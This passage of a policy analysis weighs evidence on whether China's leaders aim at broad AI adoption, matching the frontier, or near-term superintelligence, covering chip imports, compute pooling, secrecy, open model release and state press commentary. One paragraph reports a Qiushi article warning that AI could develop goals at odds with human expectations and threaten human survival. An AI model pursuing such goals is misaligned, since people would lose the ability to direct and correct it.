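*People's Daily* replied on its WeChat account on 20 October and printed a version ten days later. In the printed version, it said token figures show what the market consumes, not where the country invests or what its researchers are working on. It listed AI's uses in fusion research, on China's space station and in drug development, and praised its spread through factories, farms and hospitals. It called AI competition a marathon and said there was no need to worship foreign things.

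The newspaper was responding to people who feared that China was losing to America, but it never said that China was pursuing AGI, which would have been an obvious reply. The closest it came was mentioning a Shanghai AI Laboratory project called "AGI4S", which is aimed at scientific breakthroughs. It also compared the contest to a marathon, an odd choice for anyone who expects the contest to be over in two or three years. But the commentary was meant to reassure the public, so it is better evidence of what the Party press thinks will impress Chinese readers than of what the leaders privately expect.

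*Global Times* defended the dramas, arguing that mass use pays for research and shows engineers which problems to solve. Johnson made a very similar point, that adoption and frontier work support each other, but as a warning to Americans rather than as reassurance for people in China.

### What would each aim look like?

The table compares three possible aims of China's leaders. For each sign, it lists what we'd expect to see under each aim, what was visible by late 2026, and whether the sign helps tell the aims apart.

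| Sign | Broad economic use | Matching the frontier, without expecting superintelligence | Expecting superintelligence within years | Seen by late 2026 | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Adoption targets | Adoption targets, plus catching up and self-reliance | Dates for AGI and plans for mass job loss, or deliberate silence | Adoption targets, self-reliance and "exploring" general AI, with no dates | A little; leaders can hide their views |
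| Concentration of compute | Many sites, close to users | Large clusters at several competing companies | Most of the best chips pooled for one or two projects | Chips spread among companies and provinces | Partly; a chip shortage also limits clusters |
| Chip imports | Buy whatever is the best value | Import some for training while building a Chinese supply | Import as many as possible at once | Small numbers of H200s, for training | Yes; it best fits matching the frontier |
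| Secrecy | Little | Some, around chips and security | Strict, for fear of theft or attack | Founders discuss AGI and companies publish research; some chip work is secret | No; a small hidden project could look the same |
| Open release | Encouraged | Encouraged while behind, perhaps restricted later | Best models closed | Many strong models open, with officials discussing limits | Not yet; fear of hacking could explain the limits |

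Beijing's decision to turn away H200 chips is the most useful sign of its aims, because it gave up valuable computing power. The decision doesn't fit an expectation that superintelligence will arrive soon. Nor does it fit a concern only for economic growth, since companies could also use the chips to run AI services for customers. It makes most sense if the government wants to compete at the frontier for a long time without depending on the United States.

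Official statements about AI have become harder to interpret. *Qiushi*'s November article on an "intelligence explosion" warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for AI development to slow down, and it may express only the journal's own view. Still, if China's leaders thought superintelligence was fantasy, they would have little reason to let their main theoretical journal print it.

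The evidence on computing power is mixed. Chan found no sign in February 2026 that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. The head of China's National Data Administration has described the national computing network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered capacity. A shortage of chips can explain why China has fewer large clusters, but not why the government hasn't tried to combine what its companies own. But Graylin heard in Shanghai that companies still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips they access through partners abroad, and Beijing can't seize those chips.

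*People's Daily* also reported that the country's first pool of about 100,000 cards, which combines supercomputing with AI computing, had gone into service. A "resource pool" (资源池) can link machines in several places and divide them among many users, so it isn't necessarily a place to train one enormous model, even if its size seems comparable to an American cluster's.

Secrecy is the least useful sign of whether China is racing towards AGI. Chan points out that if Beijing wanted to hide an interest in AGI, it would probably stop company founders from talking about it. But silencing them would alert foreigners to that interest, so a careful government might let them talk.

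Of the signs that China is not racing, the open release of its models is the most likely to change. In February, Chan said a move towards closed models would be one reason to suspect a race. By July, officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, but lab leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. He suggests that they might not know about the plans, officials might disagree, or the limits might be narrower than the reports implied.

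Even a ban on releasing the strongest models wouldn't prove that China had begun racing to AGI, because officials might only want to stop criminals and foreign governments from using them for hacking. The evidence would be much stronger if the state also took chips from Alibaba and Tencent and gave them to the company with the closed model. In 2025, ChinaTalk suggested a similar test of whether the government or major investors were radically centralising resources and changing what they said in public.
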